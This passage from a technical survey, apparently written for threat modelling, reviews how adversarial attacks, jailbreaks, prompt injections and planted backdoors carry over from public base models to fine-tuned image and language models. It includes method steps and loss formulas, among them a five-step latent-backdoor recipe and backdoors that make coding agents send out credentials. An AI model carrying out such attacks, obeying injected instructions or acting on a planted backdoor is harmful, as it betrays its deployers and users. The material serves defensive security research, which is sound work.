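| Downstream Transfer Attack | 96.44% | 94.77% | 88.13% | 93.11% |

NRDM alters each image separately to distort its features at one fixed layer. It was designed to work across different tasks, not specifically for fine-tuned models, yet its average result was within 11 points of the new attack's. Much of the improvement over Ban and Dong's method therefore seems to come from tailoring the alteration to each image, though choosing the layer adds reliability.

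These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the attacks would work for an attacker who cannot query the target. Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results, and Ban and Dong reported the best of four stopping points. Such an attacker would have to choose the settings without seeing how well they worked.

### Which details of fine-tuning matter to an attacker

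Arakelyan and colleagues studied how much an attacker gains from knowing more about a fine-tuned model than which base model it came from. They fine-tuned 21 public base models on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds and flower species. The base models covered five architectures and nine ways of pretraining without labels. The researchers trained either the head alone or all the weights, and used heads of one or three layers, which produced 352 models.

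The researchers then used each model as a target and the other models from the same base as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 pairs. A surrogate might differ from its target only in the fine-tuning data, or it might share only the base with it. The researchers measured how far the success rate fell below that of a white-box attack on the target. The difference shows roughly how much less often an attack succeeds when the attacker doesn't know a given detail.

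Attacks weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the owner had retrained the whole model or only the head. Not knowing the fine-tuning dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of layers in the head had the smallest. The ranking was the same for targeted and untargeted attacks.

How the owner fine-tunes the target also seems to matter more than whether the attacker copies that method. Arakelyan and colleagues measured the entropy of the target's output, which is higher when the model spreads its confidence over many classes. Entropy on altered images varied strongly with how the target had been fine-tuned, with an F-statistic of 1,238.7 (a larger value means a clearer difference between groups). For the surrogate's fine-tuning, the statistic was 0.5, which is consistent with no effect. Entropy doesn't measure attack success, but the main results show a similar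 pattern. Surrogate attacks came close to white-box performance when the target had only a new head, but matching the other details hardly helped when the owner had retrained all the weights.

The researchers also tried attacking the base model directly, with no surrogate head. Their "backbone attack" uses projected gradient descent to maximise

L(x, x̃) = 1 − cos(f_B(x), f_B(x̃))

where f_B is the public encoder, x the original image and x̃ the altered one. The search starts from a small random change, because without one the two sets of features are identical and the gradient is zero. The attack needs no labels, no fine-tuning data and no queries.

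The backbone attack beat almost all the surrogate attacks and came close to white-box performance, regardless of how the target had been fine-tuned. This is surprising, since a surrogate fine-tuned on a similar task should resemble the target more closely than the backbone alone does. One reasonable explanation is that an attack through a surrogate's head concentrates on features that matter to that head, while the backbone attack disrupts the shared features more broadly. The backbone attack also changed the target's output probabilities more, on average, than white-box attacks did.

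Another experiment compared the backbone attack with one by an attacker who knew everything about the target except its final weights. The researchers trained pairs of models from one ResNet-50, with the same data, mode and head depth but different batch sizes (the number of images a model processes before each update). They then used one model in each pair to attack the other. Attacking the bare encoder worked at least as well on average, and they concluded that knowing the encoder's weights is about as useful as knowing every other detail. However, the attacker with the matching model also benefited from the encoder, since both models were trained from it. The experiment therefore shows only that a model trained almost identically to the target gives an attacker little beyond what the public encoder provides.

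The backbone attack clearly outperformed Square, a query-based attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, but Arakelyan and colleagues allowed Square only 10 queries per image, far fewer than usual. The result suggests that an attacker limited to a few uploads should start from the base model, but it doesn't show how that attacker would compare with one who can send thousands.

The average transfer rates also need caution, because they count every wrong answer on the altered images, including any the classifier would have got wrong without the attack. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 47.71% to 89.86% across the 21 base models. The five base models trained to predict the colours of black-and-white images had the highest rates, at 88–90%, and their rates on CIFAR-100 were 98–99%. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so some of the classifiers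 fine-tuned from these five models may have been poor even before the attack. The ranking of fine-tuning details is more useful for a threat model than any single rate.

### Choosing the answer: attacks since 2025

Earlier attacks mostly aimed for any wrong answer, and work in 2025 did the same across a wider range of tasks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) disrupted a public model's features as much as possible and measured the effect on several tasks at once. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) also targeted attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of an image. Zheng and colleagues had already shown that such damage extends beyond classification. Their attack cut a segmentation model's score, which measures how accurately it outlines objects, from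 48.13 to 15.54.

This kind of disruption may be of little use to a forger. Scrambled features usually produce a wrong answer when there are ten classes, but with only two, the head may still label the scrambled licence as forged. The forger also cannot use the private head to find out which changes would make the image pass as genuine. *Headless Horseman* cites an earlier study that examined similar attacks on a two-class model but demonstrated no successful ones.

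The targeted method of Lei and colleagues avoids this problem by moving an image's features towards those of a chosen target image. They trained a generator G to produce a separate alteration for each image by minimising

L = 2 · ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂

where E is the public encoder and xₜ the target image. The first term matches the features, and the second keeps the change small. They counted a success only when the model gave the altered image the same label as the target image, a stricter test than in most earlier work.

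The tests covered ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. With frozen encoders and a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on average 93.35% of the time when the target task was STL-10. Tailoring the alteration to each image greatly improved the attack. In a separate test on STL-10 with seven of the encoders, the generator, which does this tailoring, averaged 99.92%, compared with 76.08% for a single pattern applied to every image. The single pattern averaged only 34.94% when the target task was CIFAR-10.

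The attack also worked after full fine-tuning in most cases. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL-10 and trained generators on three image collections. The average success rate was above 99% for five of the encoders and 84.26% for the sixth, which was pretrained with ReSSL. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changed the encoders little because pretraining had already brought them close to a stable solution. The test left out the four encoders that resisted the attack best on STL-10 when frozen, so these averages probably overstate its success.

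None of these experiments used scanned documents. The closest evidence comes from Mamede and colleagues' work on deepfake detectors. Those detectors also choose between two answers, and their attackers also want a fake accepted as real. The attackers used other fine-tuned detectors as surrogates, so the experiment tests transfer between sibling and cousin models. When the researchers allowed every other detector as a surrogate and chose the best example for each image, the average success rate was 96.37%. A forger with one bare encoder could not choose among surrogates in this way, and nobody has measured how well Lei and colleagues' method works against such detectors.

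### Where transfer drops

Full fine-tuning reduces transfer much more for some attacks than for others. Arakelyan and colleagues saw transfer fall sharply when the examples came from sibling models, but not when they used the backbone attack. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Ban and Dong's perturbation averaged 63.22% against models with LoRA adapters and 50.72% against fully fine-tuned ones, while the newer attack fell only from 95.22% to 93.11%. Retraining the encoder therefore seems to protect fairly well against incidental transfer, but much less against an attack optimised to work despite retraining.

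More fine-tuning does not always help either. Ban and Dong tested a model as it trained on STL-10, and after five passes through the data it classified 55.02% of the altered images correctly. After nineteen passes, that figure had fallen to 28.96%, although accuracy on unaltered images had risen by 1.63 percentage points. This was a single run on one task, but it is a reason to test the finished model rather than assume that longer training has made it safer.

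A task unlike the pretraining data can also weaken an attack. When Lei and colleagues trained the generator on CIFAR-10 and attacked a classifier of animal photographs, the average success rate fell to 60.83%. With one encoder it was only 21.20%. Training the generator on animal photographs raised the average to 97.74%. Success may therefore depend on how closely the attacker's own images, rather than the pretraining data, match the target's task. A forger can usually obtain licence scans to train on.

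Other results show that distance does not reliably protect a model. Zhou and colleagues prepared a faint pattern with CIFAR-10 images on ImageNet encoders. For all 14 pretraining methods, it worked better against traffic-sign classifiers than against STL-10 classifiers, although traffic signs look less like ordinary photographs. House numbers were difficult for several attacks, but the type of fine-tuning mattered there too. Zheng and colleagues' attack on DINO models succeeded 37.09% of the time after full fine-tuning, 78.00% with LoRA and 90.28% with AdaptFormer, another kind of small adapter.

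Attack success varies widely when the attacker uses the wrong base model. Lei and colleagues prepared adversarial examples on one encoder and tried them on others with the same architecture and pretraining images but a different pretraining method. Examples from an encoder pretrained with SimCLR succeeded 99.77% of the time on one target and 19.59% on another. The lowest rate for any pair of encoders was 3.61%. Mamede and colleagues found a smaller but consistent effect across different architectures. When both models belonged to the same broad family, either convolutional networks or transformers, success was 3.73 percentage points higher under AutoAttack and 7.12 points higher under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

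The choice of base model can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 75.25% against models fine-tuned from a large transformer, compared with 93.07% for a small one. Success rates fell most when the base model had undergone adversarial training, staying below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA, even though the attack allowed larger perturbations (10/255) than the training had (8/255).

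## What carries over between language models and their fine-tuned versions

Language models write text instead of giving a label that is right or wrong, as image classifiers do, so researchers have to define a successful attack on them differently. In a jailbreak, a prompt gets the model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, text in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, overrides its owner's instructions. Suppose the firm also fine-tunes an open-weight chat model, one whose weights anyone can download, to answer applicants' questions and summarise their uploads. An applicant could try to make it explain how to forge a licence, or could upload a document with a line telling it to describe the licence as genuine.

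Neither attack needs a perturbation budget, because a prompt can be any text. There is also no correct label, so researchers usually have another language model judge the response. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) warns that weaker judges often count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it contains nothing harmful. This makes transfer look more common than it is.

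The base models in these experiments have already had safety training, which the attacks try to break. Some have many fine-tuned versions. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, note that developers have adapted Llama 3 models for customer service, document processing and programming. An attacker can often find out which base model a product uses. Some companies announce it, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify it from the product's answers with over 90% accuracy.

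### Prompts prepared on the base model

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of inheritance. They took eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics. They then prepared jailbreaks on the base models for 100 harmful requests and tried them on the fine-tuned versions, without using the version under attack to improve the prompts. Their success measure was

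TSR = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · Tᵢ

where N is the number of prompts, Sᵢ is 1 if prompt i works on the source model and 0 otherwise, and Tᵢ is the same for the target. This divides by all the prompts, whereas the transfer rate used for images divides only by those that fooled the surrogate, so it gives lower figures.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, over the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a standard automated search that uses a model's weights. PGP (probe-guided projection) is an attack the researchers designed to survive fine-tuning. To attack one fine-tuned version, they learned from the other four which prompts carry over, and used that to guide the search on the base model.

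| Base model of the targets | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | GCG on the base model | GCG on the target itself | PGP on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.2 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.6 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 19.0 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 9.0 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.8 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 86.2 |
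| Gemma 7B | 9.8 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 21.8 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 |

The first column of results shows how well GCG prompts optimised on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna transfer to models from other lineages, except in the top row, where Llama 2 7B is the targets' own base model. In the other seven rows, these prompts succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 21.5% for prompts optimised on the targets' own base model, which did better in six of the seven. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers optimised the first-column prompts on two models at once. In a separate test with one source model at a time, prompts from a model's own base again transferred best.

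GCG often failed on the base model too. On Llama 2 7B it succeeded for 45% of the requests, so a 24.4% success rate on the fine-tuned versions means that about 54% of the working prompts carried over. The same calculation gives 36% to 56% across the eight base models.

PGP did much better, and beat even GCG prompts prepared on the target's own weights. It relies on a pattern that the researchers found inside the base models. For Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier given only the base model's internal representation of a prompt could predict whether the prompt would still work after fine-tuning, with an accuracy of about 75% or more in the deeper layers. The classifier worked for the mathematics model even when it had been trained only on models fine-tuned on other subjects. Much of what makes a prompt transferable is therefore already present before fine-tuning.

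Methods from image research carried over less easily. Ban and Dong's attack targeted the early layers of image models because fine-tuning changed those layers least. Tan and colleagues found no similarly stable group of layers in Llama 2 7B, and their adaptation of the attack succeeded only 1.8–11.0% of the time.

The type of fine-tuning made little difference to PGP's success rate, which was up to 4 percentage points higher against models with LoRA adapters than against fully fine-tuned ones. Further training on human preferences lowered the rate by 5 to 13 points. PGP also worked on models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion weights, although the researchers fine-tuned the largest ones only with LoRA. Against those, it succeeded 52–64% of the time.

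### Shared lineage, similar models and prompts that work widely

A prompt from the base model may work on a fine-tuned version for reasons unrelated to their common origin. PGP prompts often worked on models fine-tuned from a different base model too, with success rates above 60% for many source-target pairs. Prompts from Qwen 7B worked better against fine-tuned DeepSeek models than against fine-tuned versions of Qwen 7B.

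*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. Data-specific prompts are likely to draw a harmful response given the text that most models learn from, so they tend to work on many models. Model-specific prompts exploit a peculiarity of one model and generally don't transfer. GCG usually produces model-specific prompts, which makes it a better test of lineage than a prompt that resembles ordinary conversation. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), for example, 40 conversational templates found on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b transferred at high rates to closed models from other families, though the exact rates may be inaccurate because gpt-oss-120b also judged the responses.

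Angell and colleagues measured how transfer depends on similarity. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, on 10,329 adversarial prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. To compare two models, A and B, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and linked each one to the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the overlap between the two sets of links, G_A and G_B:

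similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

For each of the 380 pairings, they then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Predictions were never poor between highly similar models, and they were sometimes also good between dissimilar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

They also tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another from a different family. The imitator learned from the other model's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts and from its own refusals of harmful ones. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had copied. An attacker without the right base model may therefore be able to make a better surrogate by training it on a product's ordinary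 answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers.

The clearest evidence that shared lineage helps attacks transfer comes from soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of words. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with about 3 billion weights on three datasets, saving copies along the way, which gave 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between two related models' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models. An applicant typing into the firm's chat window could not send a soft prompt, so this experiment helps explain why fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities but does not measure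 the firm's risk.

Several studies compare models from the same family, which usually share training data and methods but not weights. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a multi-turn attack trained on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 64.15% of the time on Qwen2.5 72B and 43–45% on two models from other families. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), prompt injections prepared with GCG on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results suggest that shared training helps attacks transfer, though neither study tests transfer between a base model and its own fine-tuned version.

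Studies of more closely related models support the same conclusion. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) studied merged models, which combine the weights of several models fine-tuned from one base. An attack designed for such families transferred across different merges, while ordinary jailbreaks transferred unevenly and plain harmful requests never succeeded. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared a released model with another trained version under 45 attack conditions. The rank correlation between attack success rates on the two models was 0.95, although average success for text injection fell from 55.8% to 31.2%. The same kinds of attack thus worked best on both models. This makes transfer to a private fine-tuned copy plausible, but the study did not measure it directly.

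### Images as a way into a language model

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can try to jailbreak them with an adversarial image. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested this on more than 40 open-weight models. The researchers optimised each image against either one model or eight at once. The images always jailbroke the models they were made for but had little or no effect on others, including ones that shared the same image encoder or language model.

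Transfer between near-identical models was mixed. When the target had the same starting weights but extra training data, an image raised its score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the model the image was made for. Transfer faded as training continued. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the score after three passes from about 30% to about 40%. Optimising against eight closely related models produced strong transfer to most targets, but never to a version whose training had an additional first stage.

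Gupta and colleagues traced the failures to the projector, a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. Each vision-language model they studied had learned its own conversion, so an image that worked on one had a different effect on another. Text bypasses the projector. When they optimised text jailbreaks on pairs of these models and tried them on 14 others, success ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model.

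*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since shown that adversarial images can transfer reliably from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. The attack designs an image to keep working after the kind of changes that fine-tuning makes to the image encoder, and adds text that tells the model how to begin its answer. The table gives success rates, in percent, for Qwen2-VL 7B and two versions fine-tuned on 3,927 examples meant to improve safety.

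| Attack prepared on the base model | Base model | Only the language model retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text alone | 15.00 | 2.31 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary adversarial image | 98.78 | 43.14 | 0.00 |
| Simulated Ensemble Attack | 99.68 | 93.08 | 86.54 |

The ordinary image failed completely once the whole model had been retrained, which agrees with the earlier negative results, but the new attack mostly still worked. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the requested opening and no refusal phrase, so the figures don't measure how harmful the answers were. In a separate test without the added text, a classifier flagged 58.18% of the fully retrained model's responses as toxic, up from 15.11% with no attack. The attack could change the image without limit, so a person would probably notice.

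The images still transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that earlier image jailbreaks often fail after minor architectural changes, and introduces a jailbreak intended to work across different models. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that ordinary adversarial images rarely transfer, but they don't justify a threat model that rules out transfer from a known base model.

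### Safety training lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning alone can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this after fine-tuning the language part of Qwen2-VL 7B on general questions and answers about images. Without any attack, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38%. Someone who tested the fine-tuned model only with attack prompts developed on the base model could easily mistake this increase for transfer.

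Suppose the firm tries 100 jailbreaks from the base model on its assistant, and 55 succeed. If the assistant also answers 45 of the same requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreaks have added only a net 10 successes. The assistant is unsafe either way, but most of the problem came from the firm's own fine-tuning, and an attacker wouldn't need the base model to exploit it.

Whether an attack appears to transfer also depends on how success is measured. When the researchers tried an ordinary adversarial image with a budget of 16/255 on the retrained model, the model failed to refuse 91.03% of the requests but gave the intended kind of answer to only 3.53%. They attribute most of that gap to weakened safety training, but this seems only partly right, because the model refused far less often with the image than without it. The image may have disrupted refusal without producing the exact opening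 that the attack aimed for. The new attack scored 99.42% on both measures, so its intended effect clearly transferred.

Lost safety training explains little of the result in Tan and colleagues' study. Without an attack, both the base models and their fine-tuned versions refused nearly all the harmful requests. There was also little sign that fine-tuning had made the models easier to jailbreak. When the researchers ran GCG directly on each model's own weights, average success on the fine-tuned versions was between 1.8 points lower and 5.6 points higher than on their base model.

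### What researchers have not tested

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their models lightly in the main experiments, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. The attacks' success rates stayed similar when they varied the number of passes and the learning rate, but they checked this only for Llama 2 7B on one dataset. All eight base models date from 2023 or 2024. No comparable study of prompt injection has taken text prepared on a base model, tried it on many fine-tuned versions and compared it with text from unrelated models. The firm therefore has better evidence on whether attacks transfer when they get models to answer forbidden questions than when they hijack document summaries.

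The largest gap is that these studies did not test whether jailbreaks found on a provider's standard closed model also work on versions that customers fine-tune through the provider's interface. An outsider can't download the weights of either model, so a search such as GCG would need a surrogate, perhaps an open-weight relative. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an attack trained on Google's open Gemma 3 27B succeeded about 70% of the time on two of Google's closed Gemini models.

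A low success rate on a closed model is also hard to interpret. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks prepared on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded on average 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less often than on several open models. This could be because the models differ or because the provider's filters blocked some attacks. A customer's fine-tuned version might have different filters, so the success rate on the standard product is a poor estimate of the rate on the customer's version.

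## Base models that an attacker has tampered with

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the base model before anyone fine-tunes it, whereas the attacks described so far use an unaltered base model. Security people agree that this is an attack, and it is what OWASP means by a transfer learning attack. In the identity case, the stranger might publish an altered image encoder, wait for the firm to build its licence checker on it, and then print a small coloured square in the corner of each forged licence. The checker would sort other licences correctly but accept any forgery with the square.

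### How a backdoor gets in

One way to tamper with a base model is through its training data. The attacker writes examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour and puts them where a developer will collect them, such as on a public website. The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough.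 For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

An attacker can instead change the weights directly by downloading a genuine model, training it further on examples with and without the trigger, and publishing the result. This affects only people who download the altered copy, but it lets the attacker design the backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

### Latent backdoors in image models

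A backdoor usually links a trigger to one of the model's answers, and those answers disappear when a user replaces the head. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, got around this by linking the trigger to the model's internal features. Suppose an attacker wants a company's future face recognition system to mistake anyone for a particular employee, whom the base model does not know. The method has five steps:

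1. The attacker collects a few photographs of the employee and many of other people, and retrains the base model on them with a temporary head.
2. The attacker searches for a pattern, confined to a small square, that gives any image features similar to the employee's at a chosen layer K.
3. The attacker adjusts the model's weights to make that match closer.
4. The attacker puts the original head back, so the employee no longer appears among the model's answers.
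5. The attacker publishes the model and advises users to freeze at least the first K layers.

The third step minimises

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F_K(x_Δ), φ)

where ℓ is the ordinary training error, F_K(x_Δ) is the output of layer K for an image with the trigger, φ is the employee's typical output at that layer, D is the mean squared difference and λ sets the balance. When the company trains its own head to recognise the employee, the head learns to link those features to the employee's name, which completes the backdoor. Lei and colleagues also matched features, but they had to work with the encoder as it was. Yao and colleagues changed the encoder so that one pattern would work on almost any image.

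The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, with a trigger covering 4% of the image and at most 50 pictures of the target. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on digits and 100% on the other three. On ordinary images, accuracy with the tampered base model was slightly higher than with a clean one on three tasks, but on faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. A company would notice that loss only if it had a clean model to compare with. In a more realistic test, they built an iris recognition system for eight volunteers and cropped five pictures of the target's iris from headshots found online. The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time.

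The backdoor depended on the frozen layers. In the face experiment, it was in the 14th of 16 layers, and the success rate fell to zero if the user retrained any earlier layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a newer attack on image encoders that addresses this weakness. The attacker simulates fine-tuning the whole model and chooses a trigger that has no effect on the published encoder but works on the simulated fine-tuned versions.

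### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place

A user's fine-tuning data normally doesn't contain the trigger, so the training never directly corrects the planted behaviour. Any change to the backdoor is a side effect of learning the new task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate that side effect for one small training step:

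L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η · (G_b · G_c)

Here L_b is the backdoor's error, which is low when the trigger works reliably, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor's error and the new task's error with respect to the model's weights. Learning the new task strengthens the backdoor if G_b · G_c is positive and weakens it if G_b · G_c is negative. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last longer by training it in more strongly or by making the two gradients point the same way.

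Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used the second approach, choosing the words of the trigger to align the gradients. They planted backdoors in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that made the models refuse to judge whether a text was positive or negative when the trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of that task, then on mathematics and programming. The success rate of a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger of rare words fell from 46% to 0% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 87% to 2% on Llama 3.2 1B. The optimised triggers still worked 99–100% of the time on all three models.

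That last result depends on how the user fine-tunes. In the second round, the researchers mixed in clean examples of the original task so that the model would not forget it. When they left these out for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the optimised trigger's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. The backdoor therefore survives best when the user wants to keep the ability that the attacker tied it to.

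Zhan and colleagues studied models that fix software by writing and running commands. The trigger, a comment in a code file, made the model send a file of login credentials to the attacker. The attacker knew what kind of work the model would do but had not seen the developer's training data. The developer trained the model on examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving tasks. The researchers compared an ordinary backdoor, which worked every time before this training, with one strengthened by both approaches. The table shows how many of 100 inputs with the trigger still set off the backdoor.

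| Model | Ordinary, after examples | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after examples | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Training on examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. Even a 7% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can put the comment in many files. But planting the backdoor cut the share of test tasks that the 30B model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the tampered model with the genuine one would notice the drop, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor in a model of that size can be both durable and inconspicuous.

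### What makes a backdoor fade

Larger changes to the weights generally do more damage to a backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested a backdoor in a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. It reports that after 25 training passes through clean data, the backdoor's success rate was at least 99% for learning rates up to 0.00003. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the success rate fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on a setting that pulls weights towards zero.

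Small adapters tend to leave backdoors in place. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analyse a linear classifier with weights W + sBA, where BA is the LoRA update and s is its scale. They prove that the update overrides the backdoor if

s > (ρ_b / ρ_e) · (σ_W / σ_BA)

where σ is the most that each matrix can stretch an input. ρ_b measures how strongly W favours the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and ρ_e how strongly the update favours the correct answer, after subtracting its own sensitivity to the trigger. If ρ_b and ρ_e are equal and W can stretch an input 20 times as much as BA, the user would have to scale the update up more than 20 times. In the language models they measured, LoRA updates were much weaker than the original weights and rarely reached the threshold. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the original weights. This choice made little difference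 to the natural weaknesses that Tan and colleagues exploited with their jailbreaks, so evidence about one kind of inheritance may not apply to the other.

A fine-tuned model can perform well on its new task and still contain the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes the model reveal its owner's hidden instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

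Even training meant to displace a backdoor can fail. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments in which they trained a second, known backdoor into models that already had one. This erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's response. Training the models to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived.

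### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

Some tampered models need no trigger in the input, because the user's own fine-tuning activates the planted behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made such models in *Watch your steps*. They repeatedly simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning and adjusted the original weights so that the model would misbehave after the simulated fine-tuning but not before it.

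Before fine-tuning, the altered Llama 3.2 3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the genuine model. After fine-tuning on each of four harmless datasets, the altered model complied with 55.5–94.7% and the genuine one with 11.0–42.7%. The method is less reliable when the user's data conflicts with the planted behaviour. A model altered to insert advertisements did so in 65.3% of its answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions.

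Other routine changes can have the same effect. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) altered models so that they would misbehave after a user compressed them or merged them with another model. The misbehaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 tests. A safety test of the downloaded file would miss the planted behaviour, so the user has to test the version they will deploy.

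### How tampering differs from natural transfer

The two are easy to confuse. The abstract of a talk at the SoCal Linux Expo (2026) lists both latent backdoors and "persistent evasion attacks" as ways one poisoned base model can compromise its fine-tuned versions. But evasion doesn't require a poisoned model, as the experiments on ordinary base models show.

| | Planted backdoor | Natural transfer |
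|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Someone who can alter the base model or its training data, and usually someone who later uses the trigger | Only the person who prepares and submits the input |
| When | Before the user downloads the base model, and usually again when the fine-tuned model is in service | Any time after the base model becomes public |
| What changes | The weights, and usually the input, which carries a prearranged trigger | Only the input |
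| Whether inspecting the file helps | Sometimes | No, because nobody has tampered with it |
| Whether replacing the file helps | Yes, if the new copy is clean and the user repeats the fine-tuning | Only if the replacement is a different base model, which will have weaknesses of its own |

Inspection helps only sometimes. A checksum reveals changes made after the supplier published the file, but it will still match if the supplier planted the backdoor or trained it in from poisoned data. Researchers have also tried to find backdoors by examining the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering the exact trigger in all fourteen tests on ordinary backdoors, though the method missed some that the researchers had deliberately disguised. The check in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) classed four results from tampered models as backdoored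 and one as suspicious, but it also classed seventeen results from clean models as suspicious and none as clean. A firm could not have used that check to choose a safe model.

### Publishing an ordinary model in order to attack its users

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could release a pretrained model and then attack the models that others fine-tune from it. The released model would work as advertised and contain no trigger. The attacker would keep a copy and use it to create adversarial examples. The researchers did not study this case separately, but their transfer experiments show what such an attacker could do.

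Publishing a base model could give an attacker two advantages over using a popular one that anyone can download. The attacker would have a better idea of which base model a customer used, and could make that model unusually close to the finished product. Suppose the attacker published a ready-made licence checker, and the firm fine-tuned it on its own scans. The attacker's copy would already have the classes "genuine" and "forged", so the attacker could aim ordinary adversarial examples at the desired answer. In the digit experiments, such examples transferred far better to a target fine-tuned directly from the surrogate than to one that only shared its base model, though the tiny fine-tuning set may have exaggerated the difference.

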